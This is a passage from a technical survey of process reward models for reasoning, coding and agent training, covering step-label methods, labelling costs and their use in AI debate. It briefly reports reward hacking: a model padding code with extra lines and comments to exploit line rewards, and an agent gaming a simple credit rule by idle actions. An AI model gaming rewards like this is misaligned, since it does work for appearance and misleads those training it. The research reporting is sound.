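Line rewards alone improved all six results, by 0.2 to 4.9 points, but using the PRM only for the value model worked about as well. So a PRM can help training without becoming a reward that the model can exploit. The model did exploit the line rewards here, by padding its programs with extra lines and comments, until Dai and colleagues changed the scoring.

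The gains also depended on response length and the PRM's training data. The PRM helped with responses of more than about 100 tokens but made little difference, or slightly hurt, on shorter ones. With the PRM trained on all the labelled programs, Doubao-Lite scored 26.9% on LiveCodeBench, worse than with no PRM. The 29.8% in the table came from training the PRM only on failed programs with a salvageable beginning.

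Yu and colleagues used a much larger step as their unit and relied on search, without training the model. At each step, the model reasons about its approach, writes a complete program, runs it on tests, criticises the result and scores it. The search combines this score with measurements from the run and continues from the best candidates. On 162 competition-style problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 40.1% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 53.1% with best-of-N and 59.9% with the search, using tests it wrote itself. When the benchmark's own tests guided the search, it solved 77.8%.

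Running the code mattered most. Without it, the search solved only 43.8%, even though the model still reasoned about its programs and criticised them. Scoring each line of reasoning instead of each finished program gave 38.3% at best. Yu and colleagues conclude that line scores are less effective because they are based on incomplete thoughts, but the line-scoring versions also lacked execution results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring by line. They also found that trained PRMs did worse than the model's own critiques. Those PRMs were trained on 13,644 machine-made labels or 836 human-checked ones, compared with 800,000 in PRM800K, so this is weak evidence of what a well-trained PRM could do.

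Later work gives step scores a supporting role. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward on running the code wherever possible and using process rewards only where that falls short. One method it covers, Posterior-GRPO, rewards good reasoning only if the resulting code passes.

### Replaying a decision in a codebase

An agent that fixes a bug in a real project may read dozens of files and run many commands before it submits a change, which makes credit assignment difficult, as *SWE-MILE* (2026) points out. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) studies process reward models for such agents as an alternative to reinforcement learning that needs less compute. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) keeps the test reward and has the model refine it by assessing its own behaviour.

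Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, score a decision by trying a different one. They pick up to four decisions in an attempt, favouring file edits and moments when the model was unsure. For each, they restore the codebase to its earlier state, sample another action and let the agent continue to the end. The decision's advantage is then

A = R(original attempt) − R(alternative attempt),

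where each R is 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose three of eight attempts succeed. In their version of GRPO, every step of a successful attempt gets 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. With replay, a selected decision in that attempt gets 1 if the alternative fails and 0 if it also succeeds, because the decision then seems to have made no difference. A single replay is a noisy test, since the agent may have got lucky later on.

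A 14-billion-parameter model trained with replay solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The model solved 36.4% when trained with GRPO and 39.1% with the method from *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which uses a PRM that follows a written list of criteria. Replay used 321 GPU-hours and GRPO used 188, but giving GRPO the same training time as replay raised its result only to 36.7%. Replay needs tasks that behave the same way each time, so the team filtered its training set for such tasks.

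### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Replays cost computing time. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, avoid them by using coincidences in the attempts they already have. When an agent tries the same task eight times, it often arrives at the same web page or room more than once. Their method, GiGPO, groups the actions taken from each such state and compares what followed them. The advantage of an action is

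A = A(whole attempt) + ω × A(step),

where A(whole attempt) is the usual GRPO comparison, ω is a weight that they set to 1, and A(step) is the action's later reward minus the average later reward of all actions taken from the same state. One version also divides by the standard deviation. A reward counts for less the further in the future it comes.

For example, an agent on a page of search results opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another attempt, it clicks through to the next page of results and never finds the product. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.95, opening the wrong product gets 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, opening the right one gets 0.95 and clicking to the next page gets 0. Subtracting the average of 0.60 gives step advantages of about +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. This ranks the three actions correctly, but opening the wrong product still earns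 credit because the agent recovered.

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with up to 50 actions, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Compared with GRPO, the version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 72.8% to 86.1% on ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 67.4% on WebShop. The gains for a 7-billion-parameter model were similar, at 12.6 and 9.1 points. The extra calculation took about half a second in a six-minute training round. Removing either part of the advantage made the results worse, so the step comparison supplements the outcome reward. That comparison depends on states recurring, and GiGPO is equivalent to GRPO when none do.

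### Asking a model whether each step helped

In November 2026, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, tried a more direct approach. They took an existing decision model, which answers yes/no questions with probabilities, and asked it whether each step had made progress towards completing the task. They didn't train it or give it any step labels. The new advantage is

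A = A(RL method) + w × (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1),

where p is the decision model's probability for the step, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation over all steps in attempts at the same task, and w is a weight. This gives the agent something to learn from even when every attempt fails, which happened on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks in the first round of training.

The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter agent. They come from Fan and colleagues' own runs, so the GRPO and GiGPO results differ from those above.

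| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO + decision model | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO + decision model | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |

These are the largest gains from step-level feedback among the code and agent studies described here. Most of the WebShop test goals also appeared in training, but the decision model still raised GRPO's result on new goals from 69.2% to 77.0%. Scoring cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run. However, the evidence comes from only one small agent and two simulated environments. Adding the decision model to GiGPO also lowered success on two-object household tasks in familiar rooms by 13 points.

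Results depended heavily on which actions earned credit. Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a simple rule that gave credit to any valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule but achieved nothing. After 60 rounds it solved 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model.

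Even good judgements of steps can train an agent badly if the training compares different kinds of steps. An untrained WebShop agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases scored 0.08 on average and its searches 0.46. When the training compared all steps with each other, the agent learned to avoid buying, and purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 attempts within three rounds. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches. Scoring debate turns could cause the same problem. If an untrained critic's counterexamples are usually bad, comparing them with safer kinds of criticism might teach it to stop offering counterexamples.

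### What carries over to a debate

A debate is more like these tasks than like a written solution to a mathematics problem. A turn is a long piece of text, like a revised program, and the other debater's reply changes the situation, much as a website changes after a click. But a debate has far fewer steps. Each side spoke twice in the debate about divisibility by 24, while an ALFWorld agent may act 50 times. When one reward covers two turns instead of 50 actions, it is much easier to tell which of them affected the outcome, so scoring each turn may add less than the gains above suggest. It may be harder to tell which of the many claims within a turn mattered.

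GiGPO's shortcut of comparing actions taken from the same state won't help much either, because two debates almost never have the same transcript after the first turn. The designer has to create shared states deliberately, as Kenton and colleagues do when they sample several versions of the same turn. This is close to replaying a decision in a codebase, but a transcript is much easier to restore than a codebase.

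Unlike these tasks, most debates have no execution result. Tests, a household simulator or a check of the purchase decided success in all the training experiments above, and even the decision model was given the outcome of the attempt before it judged the steps. In a debate, it would be given the verdict instead, and an alternative turn that leads to a better verdict may only have been more persuasive. If the debate is about a program, the judge could run the program, but a debate about where to go on holiday has nothing to run.

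## What do human step labels cost?

When no program can check a step, a person has to read it. The early mathematics experiments paid people to read thousands of steps, and their procedures show what work a designer would pay for if people scored debate turns.

### How two teams collected labels

Uesato and colleagues showed each annotator a problem, the dataset's solution and a model's solution, and asked them to identify the first step with a major mistake, if any. That one answer labeled every step, because steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. The final training set had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, or about six per solution.

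Good annotators were hard to find, even for grade-school problems. Candidates had to find the first mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and only 21 of 91 qualified. The team gave some problems to more than one annotator and dropped anyone who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. Dropping these annotators and the ambiguous problems removed about 20% of the data.

The remaining annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time in the training data, which came from problems that the model usually got wrong. On solutions with right final answers, raters agreed 87% of the time about whether the reasoning was sound, but most of those solutions were sound, so even two careless raters would often agree. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.915 for the training data and only 0.34 for the solutions with right answers. Uesato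 and colleagues explain that solutions with wrong answers usually contain a clear mistake, while errors in solutions with right answers can be subtle.

Lightman and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, collecting 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions for PRM800K. These counts include quality checks and unfinished work that they later removed. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. The labellers saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but no worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method. To qualify, each labeller took a 30-question screening test and had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers kept mixing in test questions after that and removed labellers whose work got worse.

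At first, labellers rated several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and many solutions stalled in steps that were reasonable but made no progress. The team switched to complete solutions written in advance, and labellers stopped at the first step they rated negative. Uesato and colleagues tried asking people to correct the mistaken step but gave up, partly because they couldn't easily measure whether two corrections agreed, so marking a mistake seems much easier to specify as a task than correcting it.

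### Why stopping at the first error saves money

In one PRM800K example, a model takes 16 steps to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The third step factorises 200,000 wrongly. The labeller marked the first two steps neutral and the third negative, rated four alternatives to the third step, and finished in under five minutes without having to label the other 13 steps.

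A labeller who only had to say whether the whole solution was right, without knowing the correct final answer, would still have to read until they found a mistake, or to the end if there was none. Lightman and colleagues therefore argue that finding the first mistake takes about as much work as judging the whole solution. The only extra work is to say where the mistake is.

This argument assumes that a person has to judge the outcome too. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) counts labels instead and reaches a conclusion less favourable to process supervision. For N questions with n solutions each and m steps per solution, process supervision needs about N × n × m labels and outcome supervision needs N × n. In the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, process supervision therefore needs four times as many labels. When each question has one known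 answer, outcome supervision needs only N answers, however many solutions the model writes.

Debate is closer to the case that Lightman and colleagues describe. If the question has no answer key, a judge must read the debate to reach a verdict, so outcome supervision takes more work than in mathematics, where it takes almost none.

### Which solutions are worth labelling?

Labelling a solution with an obvious mistake does little to improve a good PRM. Active learning uses the current model to choose which examples people label next. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues chose convincing wrong answers, the ones their PRM rated highest. They did this in ten rounds and retrained the PRM on the new labels between rounds. Only 13% of the solutions from these rounds reached the correct answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct.

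Lightman and colleagues estimated the saving by again using the large PRM in place of human labellers. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem. In each training set, 80% of the solutions were the wrong ones it scored highest, and the other 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. By comparing the trend lines with and without this selection, they estimated that each label on a selected solution was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen ones. If that carried over to human labels, 75,000 selected solutions would be as useful for training as 195,000 random ones. However, the largest selected set fell slightly below its trend line, and retraining the small PRM during the process made it unstable and brought no improvement.

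The method needs known final answers to identify convincing solutions that are wrong. The counterpart in debate is a case where the judge picks the wrong answer, since the winner probably said something convincing and false. Designers can find such debates on practice questions with known answers, but not on the questions where they most want to use debate.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selects solutions for labelling without an answer key. Its PRM has many output layers that each score every step separately. A solution is selected if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average score is uncertain or the layers disagree. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method needed only half the labels to match the accuracy of labelling everything. It could also work for debate turns, but if every layer confidently scores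 a false step as correct, nobody will look at it. The answer-key method avoids this weakness.

### Prices for people and for models

Labelling steps by hand is feasible for easy material, although V, Rathee and Anand (2025) call hand labelling infeasible in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*. For a test set of questions about images, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, paid 13 people with university-level education about $37 a day each for three days. These workers labelled 26,950 steps in 2,866 solutions for roughly $1,440, which is 5 cents a step or 50 cents a solution.

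Hard proofs take longer to label. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians labeled 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. The work took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about 16 minutes a step and two and a half hours a solution. The paper gives no price, but at $50 an hour, each step would cost about $13.

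The two rates lead to very different budgets. All the labels collected for PRM800K would cost about $58,000 at the VisualPRM rate and take about 290,000 hours at the Hard2Verify rate. Most of the difference comes from the difficulty of the material and the standard of checking, so a budget for debate depends mainly on what the debaters argue about.

Model-written labels are far cheaper than human ones. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of 8.3 cents for a person to classify a TikTok comment and 0.1 cents for GPT-5.2 to do it. Classifying a comment is easier than checking a proof, but the price of step labels has fallen too. Duan and colleagues used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to label 563,030 solutions. They estimate that this took roughly 0.9 billion generated tokens, or about 1,500 per solution.

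At the May 2026 prices listed in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026), generating that much text would cost about $500 with the open model GPT-OSS and about $21,000 with Claude Opus 4.7, not counting the cost of reading the solutions. Paying people 50 cents a solution would cost about $280,000.

A cheap model may be good enough for some of this work. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) found that two cheap open models agreed with human pass/fail grades about as well as the best closed models, at a quarter to a hundredth of the cost. However, the models had a correct proof and a marking scheme for each problem, which someone had to supply, and they graded whole proofs rather than single steps. The accuracy of model-written step labels is a separate problem from their price.

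### Why the first error is a bad place to stop a debate

In a written solution, one author builds each step on the last, so a mistake usually affects the later steps. Duan and colleagues also label only up to the first mistake, because they consider the correctness of later steps hard to define. In a debate, however, the next speaker tries to expose the mistake rather than build on it.

In the debate about divisibility by 24, the proposer's opening turn is false. Under the PRM800K procedure, labelling would stop there, and the critic's objection and counterexample would get no labels. The rule used by Uesato and colleagues would be worse, because it marks everything after the first mistake as incorrect, including the critic's two true turns.

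A milder version of this problem appeared in mathematics when models began to correct themselves. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) tested three existing PRMs on solutions with right final answers, some with no mistakes and others with mistakes that the model later fixed. The PRMs classified 98%, 93% and 79% of the flawless solutions as correct, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of the self-corrected ones.

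Their remedy was to label every step under two rules. A step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect, while a step that fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach is correct. These rules give sensible labels for the debate about 24, marking the proposer's two turns incorrect and the critic's two correct. Wang and colleagues also had people label every step, because recent models can repair their own reasoning.

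Corrections should matter more in debate than in a single model's solution. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reasoning models mostly confirm an answer when they re-examine it, whereas a critic in a debate is rewarded for disagreeing.

A debate also has two speakers, which creates difficulties that these rules don't settle. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes judging only the reasoning that the model hasn't retracted. But a critic can't retract a proposer's claim, which stays in dispute until the proposer concedes or the judge decides. A critic may also assume a false claim to refute it, for example by saying "suppose 24 really is the smallest such number". A labeller therefore has to track who is asserting what, as well as whether each sentence is true.

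Applying the first-error rule to each debater separately would let labellers keep labelling the critic's turns after the proposer's first error. However, a proposer that used its second turn to admit a mistake would get no credit. The labeller would also still have to read the proposer's later turns to understand the critic's replies, so the rule would no longer save much reading.

### How much would a judge have to read?

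In a debate with six turns of 150 words each, a judge who scores each turn as they go reads 900 words, the same as a judge who gives only a verdict. The extra time is spent deciding on six scores.

A designer might prefer a fresh judge for each turn, so that a good first impression doesn't affect the later scores. Each judge then has to read everything up to the turn in question:

150 + 300 + 450 + 600 + 750 + 900 = 3,150 words.

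For n turns of L words each, one judge reads nL words and fresh judges read Ln(n + 1)/2 in total, or (n + 1)/2 times as many. If each fresh judge also needs to see how the debate ended, all six read the full 900 words. The table assumes a reading speed of 200 words a minute and pay of $12 an hour, about what annotators earned in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* It leaves out thinking time, which could easily be longer than reading time.

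| Who scores the turns | Words read | Minutes | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, reading in order | 900 | 4.5 | $0.90 |
| Fresh judges, each reading up to one turn | 3,150 | 15.75 | $3.15 |
| Fresh judges, each reading the whole debate | 5,400 | 27 | $5.40 |

Background material widens the gap. If the debate is about a 1,500-word solution that every judge must read, one judge reads 2,400 words, while six fresh judges, each reading up to the turn they judge, read 12,150 in total.

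Writing often costs more than reading for a model judge. *OmitEHR* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to label the records of 5,000 hospital admissions for $678. The model read seven times as many tokens as it wrote, but the writing cost slightly more. At the May 2026 price of GPT 5.4, six fresh judges would read the 3,150 words for about one cent. If each also wrote 300 tokens of reasoning, that would add nearly three cents. Eight votes on every turn, the number that Kenton and colleagues take on each debate, would bring the total to about 30 cents. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) attributes that waste to classifying one text at a time. Scoring several turns in one request would cost less, but a judge who saw all six turns at once would no longer be fresh.

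People could also produce material that a model judge reuses. For *HaPRL* (2026), one person spent 27.6 hours answering 1,104 questions about images while software recorded where they looked and what they found. A model then compared each new attempt with this record. In debate, an expert could write one analysis of each question, and a model could use it to score every debate on that question. The amount of human work would then depend on the number of questions, not turns, but this would work only for questions the expert can already answer.

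## How are step labels made from rollouts, and how accurate are they?

A model can label the steps of a solution without anyone reading them. It samples continuations from a partial solution and runs each one, called a rollout or completion, to its end. If rollouts often reach the right answer, the steps so far are probably sound, but if none do, one of those steps is probably wrong. In mathematics, the check compares each rollout's answer with the known final answer. Dai and colleagues labelled lines of code this way, using unit tests as the check.

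### Finishing a solution many times

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, worked out the version that later projects commonly copied. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they cut a solution off after step i and have a second model, the completer, finish it N times. A program compares the N final answers a₁, …, a_N with the known answer a*. The result becomes one of two labels:

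- hard label: yᵢ = 1 if at least one aⱼ equals a*, and 0 otherwise
- soft label: yᵢ = (number of aⱼ equal to a*) / N

Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:15, and a model has to work out the journey time in minutes. The right answer is 215. The table shows a flawed solution, with invented results for eight completions from each step.

| Step | Is it correct? | Right answers out of 8 | Hard label | Soft label |
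|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. From 9:40 to 10:00 is 20 minutes | Yes | 7 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 2. From 10:00 to 13:00 is 4 hours, or 240 minutes | No | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 3. From 13:00 to 13:15 is 15 minutes | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. The total is 275 minutes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One completion corrected the mistake in step 2 by recounting the hours. The hard labels therefore mark step 2 as correct and place the first error in step 3, even though step 3 is true. The soft labels at least drop suddenly at step 2.

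*Math-Shepherd* used a completer with 7 billion parameters and eight completions per step to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, then trained its PRM on the hard labels. The paper checked the labelling method against 160 GSM8K steps annotated by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four completions per step, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. Labels from an older method, which looks for matching steps in reference solutions, matched about 75% of the time.

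More completions made the hard labels worse, which the *Math-Shepherd* team attributes to false positives. The arithmetic is simple. If a completer has a chance q of recovering from a wrong step, the chance that at least one of N completions succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

With q = 0.05, the chance that at least one completion succeeds is 19% for 4 completions, 34% for 8 and 96% for 64. With enough completions, almost any step would get a hard label of 1, even a wrong one. With too few, a correct step can be labeled 0. On a hard problem where only 10% of completions from a correct step succeed, eight completions would all fail 43% of the time.

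The labels were still good enough to train a solver. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got 77.9% of GSM8K problems right before reinforcement learning. Training raised this to 81.8% with an ORM's reward at the end of each solution, and to 84.1% with the PRM's reward after every step. On MATH, the three figures were 28.6%, 31.3% and 33.0%.

This experiment gave the solver a separate reward for each step, unlike the experiments that merged step scores into one number. But the PRM was also trained on labels from eight completions per step, while the ORM was trained only on whether each solution's final answer was right. The advantage may therefore come from better-informed rewards as well as from their timing. The comparison also lacks a solver trained by reinforcement learning with the answer check itself as the reward, which DeepSeek later chose for R1.

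### Finding the first error with fewer completions

Completing a ten-step solution eight times from each step takes 80 completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, from Google, describes a method called OmegaPRM that needs fewer. A PRM can learn from labels that stop at the first error, so OmegaPRM only has to find that error.

To find the first error in a solution with a wrong answer, OmegaPRM samples completions from the solution's midpoint. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. If none does, the search moves to the first half. It keeps halving until one step remains. In the paper's example, a quarter of the completions from step 4 succeed, half of those from step 6 succeed, and none from step 7 do, so three rounds place the first error in step 7.

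For a solution with eight steps, at eight completions per round, this takes 24 completions instead of 64. In general, with k completions per round and M steps, the number of completions grows with k log M rather than kM.

OmegaPRM also reuses its completions. A completion with a wrong answer is another flawed solution that shares its opening steps with the previous one, so the search can continue from there. The method favours wrong answers that branch off from prefixes with high success rates, because the model should have been able to avoid those mistakes. Lightman and colleagues similarly sent convincing wrong answers to their labellers. With the same computing budget, Google's team generated 15 million labelled examples with OmegaPRM and 200,000 by running completions from every step.

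The improvement in accuracy was much smaller. The paper's abstract reports that Gemini Pro's success rate on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%. However, a plain majority vote over 64 solutions reached 67.2%, so the PRM added 2.2 points. A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K added 0.4 points.

Binary search has the same weakness as hard labels. In the train example, a search that started after step 2 would find one successful rollout and move past the real error.

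Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, also reduce the number of completions, by starting with six from each prefix and adding more, up to 32, only while the success rate remains uncertain.

### A direct test of step labels

A PRM can be good at choosing right answers without being good at finding wrong steps. *ProcessBench* (2024), by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, tests the second ability directly. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four sources, ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none, and a model has to do the same. Its score is

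F1 = 2 × a₁ × a₂ / (a₁ + a₂),

where a₁ is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact first error, and a₂ is the share of flawless solutions that it accepts. A model that accepted everything would have a₂ = 100% but a₁ = 0, so it would score zero.

ProcessBench also shows that solutions with right final answers contain wrong steps more often when the problems are harder. Experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of such solutions from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. This matters for rollouts because a completion that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning still counts as a success. The PRM from *Math-Shepherd* scored only 31.5 on average on ProcessBench.

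### People, a model judge and rollouts compared

Zhang and colleagues, from the Qwen team at Alibaba that also produced ProcessBench, compared three sources of step labels by training a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each. The human labels came from PRM800K. For the other two sources, they labelled the same 860,000 solutions with rollouts and with a judge, a 72-billion-parameter language model that checked each solution's steps.

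The first five result columns in the table give F1 scores on ProcessBench. The last gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks when the PRM chose among eight solutions.

| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
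| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was best at finding errors, even though it had less than a third of the data and only MATH problems to learn from. The PRM trained on rollout labels did best on GSM8K but fell far behind on the two hardest sets. The comparison between rollouts and the judge is cleaner because both labelled the same solutions, whereas the human labels in PRM800K are for different solutions, written by a different model.

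The three PRMs rank in the opposite order on Best-of-8, but their scores span only one percentage point. All three did worse than a majority vote, which got 66.2%.

### Why rollouts mislabel steps

A rollout label estimates the value of a prefix for one particular completer. Zhang and colleagues blame the poor F1 scores mainly on the difference between this value and the correctness of the latest step. Rollouts from a debate turn would also depend on the completer. The completing models would play both debaters, and a judge would replace the answer key.

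The scores on OlympiadBench fit this explanation. The PRM trained on rollout labels accepted only 41.3% of the error-free solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1%. On problems this hard, completions often fail even from a correct prefix, so the rollout-trained PRM may have learned to treat difficulty as a sign of error. It also located the first error in only 12.7% of the solutions with errors, compared with 35.7% for the PRM trained on human labels.

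Best-of-8 doesn't reveal these mistakes because it checks only the final answer. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning counts as a success, so a PRM that rejects it can lose points. When Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, the PRM trained on PRM800K found the error in 38.2% of cases on average, while one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels found it in 3.8%.

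Some PRMs seemed to score solutions mainly by their final answer, much as ORMs do. In four of the public PRMs, the last step, which usually contains the answer, got the lowest score in a solution more than 40% of the time.

The difference between value and correctness also affects how to combine step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, which makes sense if each is the probability that its step is correct. But if the scores are values, such as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the last one is already the estimated chance of success, and multiplying them gives a misleading 0.50. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked better for PRMs based on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked better for the other two kinds.

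### Keeping the labels that two methods agree on

Rollouts and a model judge make different kinds of mistakes, so a label is more likely to be right when they agree. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods put the first error in the same step. This consensus filtering kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on the remaining solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

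They then applied the filter to 3 million solutions, kept 1.5 million, and released a 7-billion-parameter PRM that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. A PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5, and the 72-billion-parameter judge scored 61.2 when asked to find the errors itself. In best-of-8 selection, the released PRM scored 67.6%, compared with 66.2% for majority vote. The PRM therefore did more than copy the judge, though the method still depended on it.

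Filtering may also explain why studies disagree about hard and soft labels. *Math-Shepherd* found little difference between PRMs trained on the two. Google's team found that PRMs trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference before filtering, but a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. A correct step in a difficult problem might get a soft label of 0.25. Once a judge has confirmed that the step is correct, 0.25 mostly reflects the problem's difficulty, so a PRM trained to predict it learns more about difficulty than about correctness.

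Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one success out of eight before counting a step as correct. Performance fell as they raised the threshold. A stricter rule rejects some lucky recoveries, but it also rejects many correct steps on hard problems.

Eight completions give a noisy estimate of a step's success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate will be 25% or lower about one time in seven. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends training on the count, such as two successes out of eight, instead of treating 0.25 as the true value. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that positive labels are least reliable for the steps with the fewest successes.

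### Correcting for the completer's ability

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried to clean up rollout labels without a stronger judge. It compared the labels from four completers with the expert labels in ProcessBench. When the rollouts placed the first error too early, the completer usually had trouble with the whole problem. The completer had often repaired the real mistake when the rollouts placed the error too late. For the stronger completers, these late labels were concentrated on problems they usually solved.

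Their correction uses the completer's success rate on the question when it starts from scratch, which they call its self-confidence. For a step with success rate c on a question with self-confidence S, the corrected label is

y = min(c / S, 1).

If a completer solves a hard problem 25% of the time both from scratch and after a certain step, the step has not lowered the success rate, so its label becomes 1. Ding and colleagues apply this formula only to the first step with no successful completions and the two steps before it. Earlier steps get ordinary hard labels.

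In the train example, suppose the completer's success rate from scratch is 0.875. The first step with no successes is step 3, so the correction covers steps 1 to 3. Step 1 gets 0.875/0.875 = 1, and step 2 gets 0.125/0.875 ≈ 0.14 instead of the hard label of 1. Step 3 still gets 0, even though the step is true.

They also reduce the number of completions by running them only on solutions with wrong answers. If the model usually solves a problem, they treat every step in its solutions with right answers as correct. With a 1.5-billion-parameter completer, the method used 6% of the computation of ordinary rollout labelling. The resulting PRM scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, and adding data from two larger models raised the score to 59.1, compared with 56.5 from human labels.

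Despite the higher average, the better of the two PRMs scored below human labels on OlympiadBench, 45.9 against 50.7. On GSM8K it scored 80.9 against 68.2. It still rejected more than half of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions. Dividing by self-confidence can't help when a completer never succeeds, because the result is still zero.

### Training a judge that explains its decision

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwiser*, changed both the label and the model that learns from it. A hard label treats a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%, since some completions succeed in both cases. One of their alternatives compares the success rate after a step with the rate before it:

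y = 1 if Q(after) / Q(before) > γ, and 0 otherwise,

where γ is a threshold such as 0.8. In the train example, step 2 lowers the rate from 0.875 to 0.125. The ratio is 0.14, so this rule catches the mistake that the hard label missed. Another version adds a bonus for progress to the success rate, following Setlur and colleagues.

Most PRMs read a step and output a score, but Xiong and colleagues trained theirs to write an analysis of the step before giving a verdict. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matched the rollout label. They also taught the solver to divide its reasoning into complete logical steps instead of splitting it at every blank line, which reduced the average number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

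This table shows average F1 on ProcessBench for 7-billion-parameter judges.

| Label | Score only | Written analysis and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Any completion succeeds | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Success rate plus progress bonus | 39.7 | 61.9 |
| Ratio of success rates | 35.7 | 60.5 |

Better labels alone made little difference, and the larger gain came from the new kind of judge, which could make use of them. When Xiong and colleagues used the ratio labels and reinforcement learning without the written analysis, the score fell from 60.5 to 47.9. A judge that reasons can check a calculation using the mathematics it has already learned, so it may depend less on the accuracy of each label.

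The training data had to contain equal numbers of good and bad steps. Without this balance, the judge learned to approve most steps, and its score again fell to 47.9. Making the labels took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors, with sixteen completions per step for solutions to 40,000 problems.

### Learning which step was weakest

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains its PRM without completions. The only training signal is whether each solution's final answer was right, and the method assumes that a solution is correct only if every step is correct.

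For each prefix, the PRM estimates the probability pₜ that it already contains an error. A weighted average turns these into one prediction for the whole solution:

p = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / [exp(p₁/α) + … + exp(pₙ/α)].

The more suspicious a prefix looks, the more weight it gets, and a smaller α strengthens this effect. Training pushes p towards 1 when the final answer is wrong and towards 0 when it's right.

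Using the largest pₜ as the prediction turned the PRM into an ORM. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so the PRM could predict the final answer from that prefix alone.

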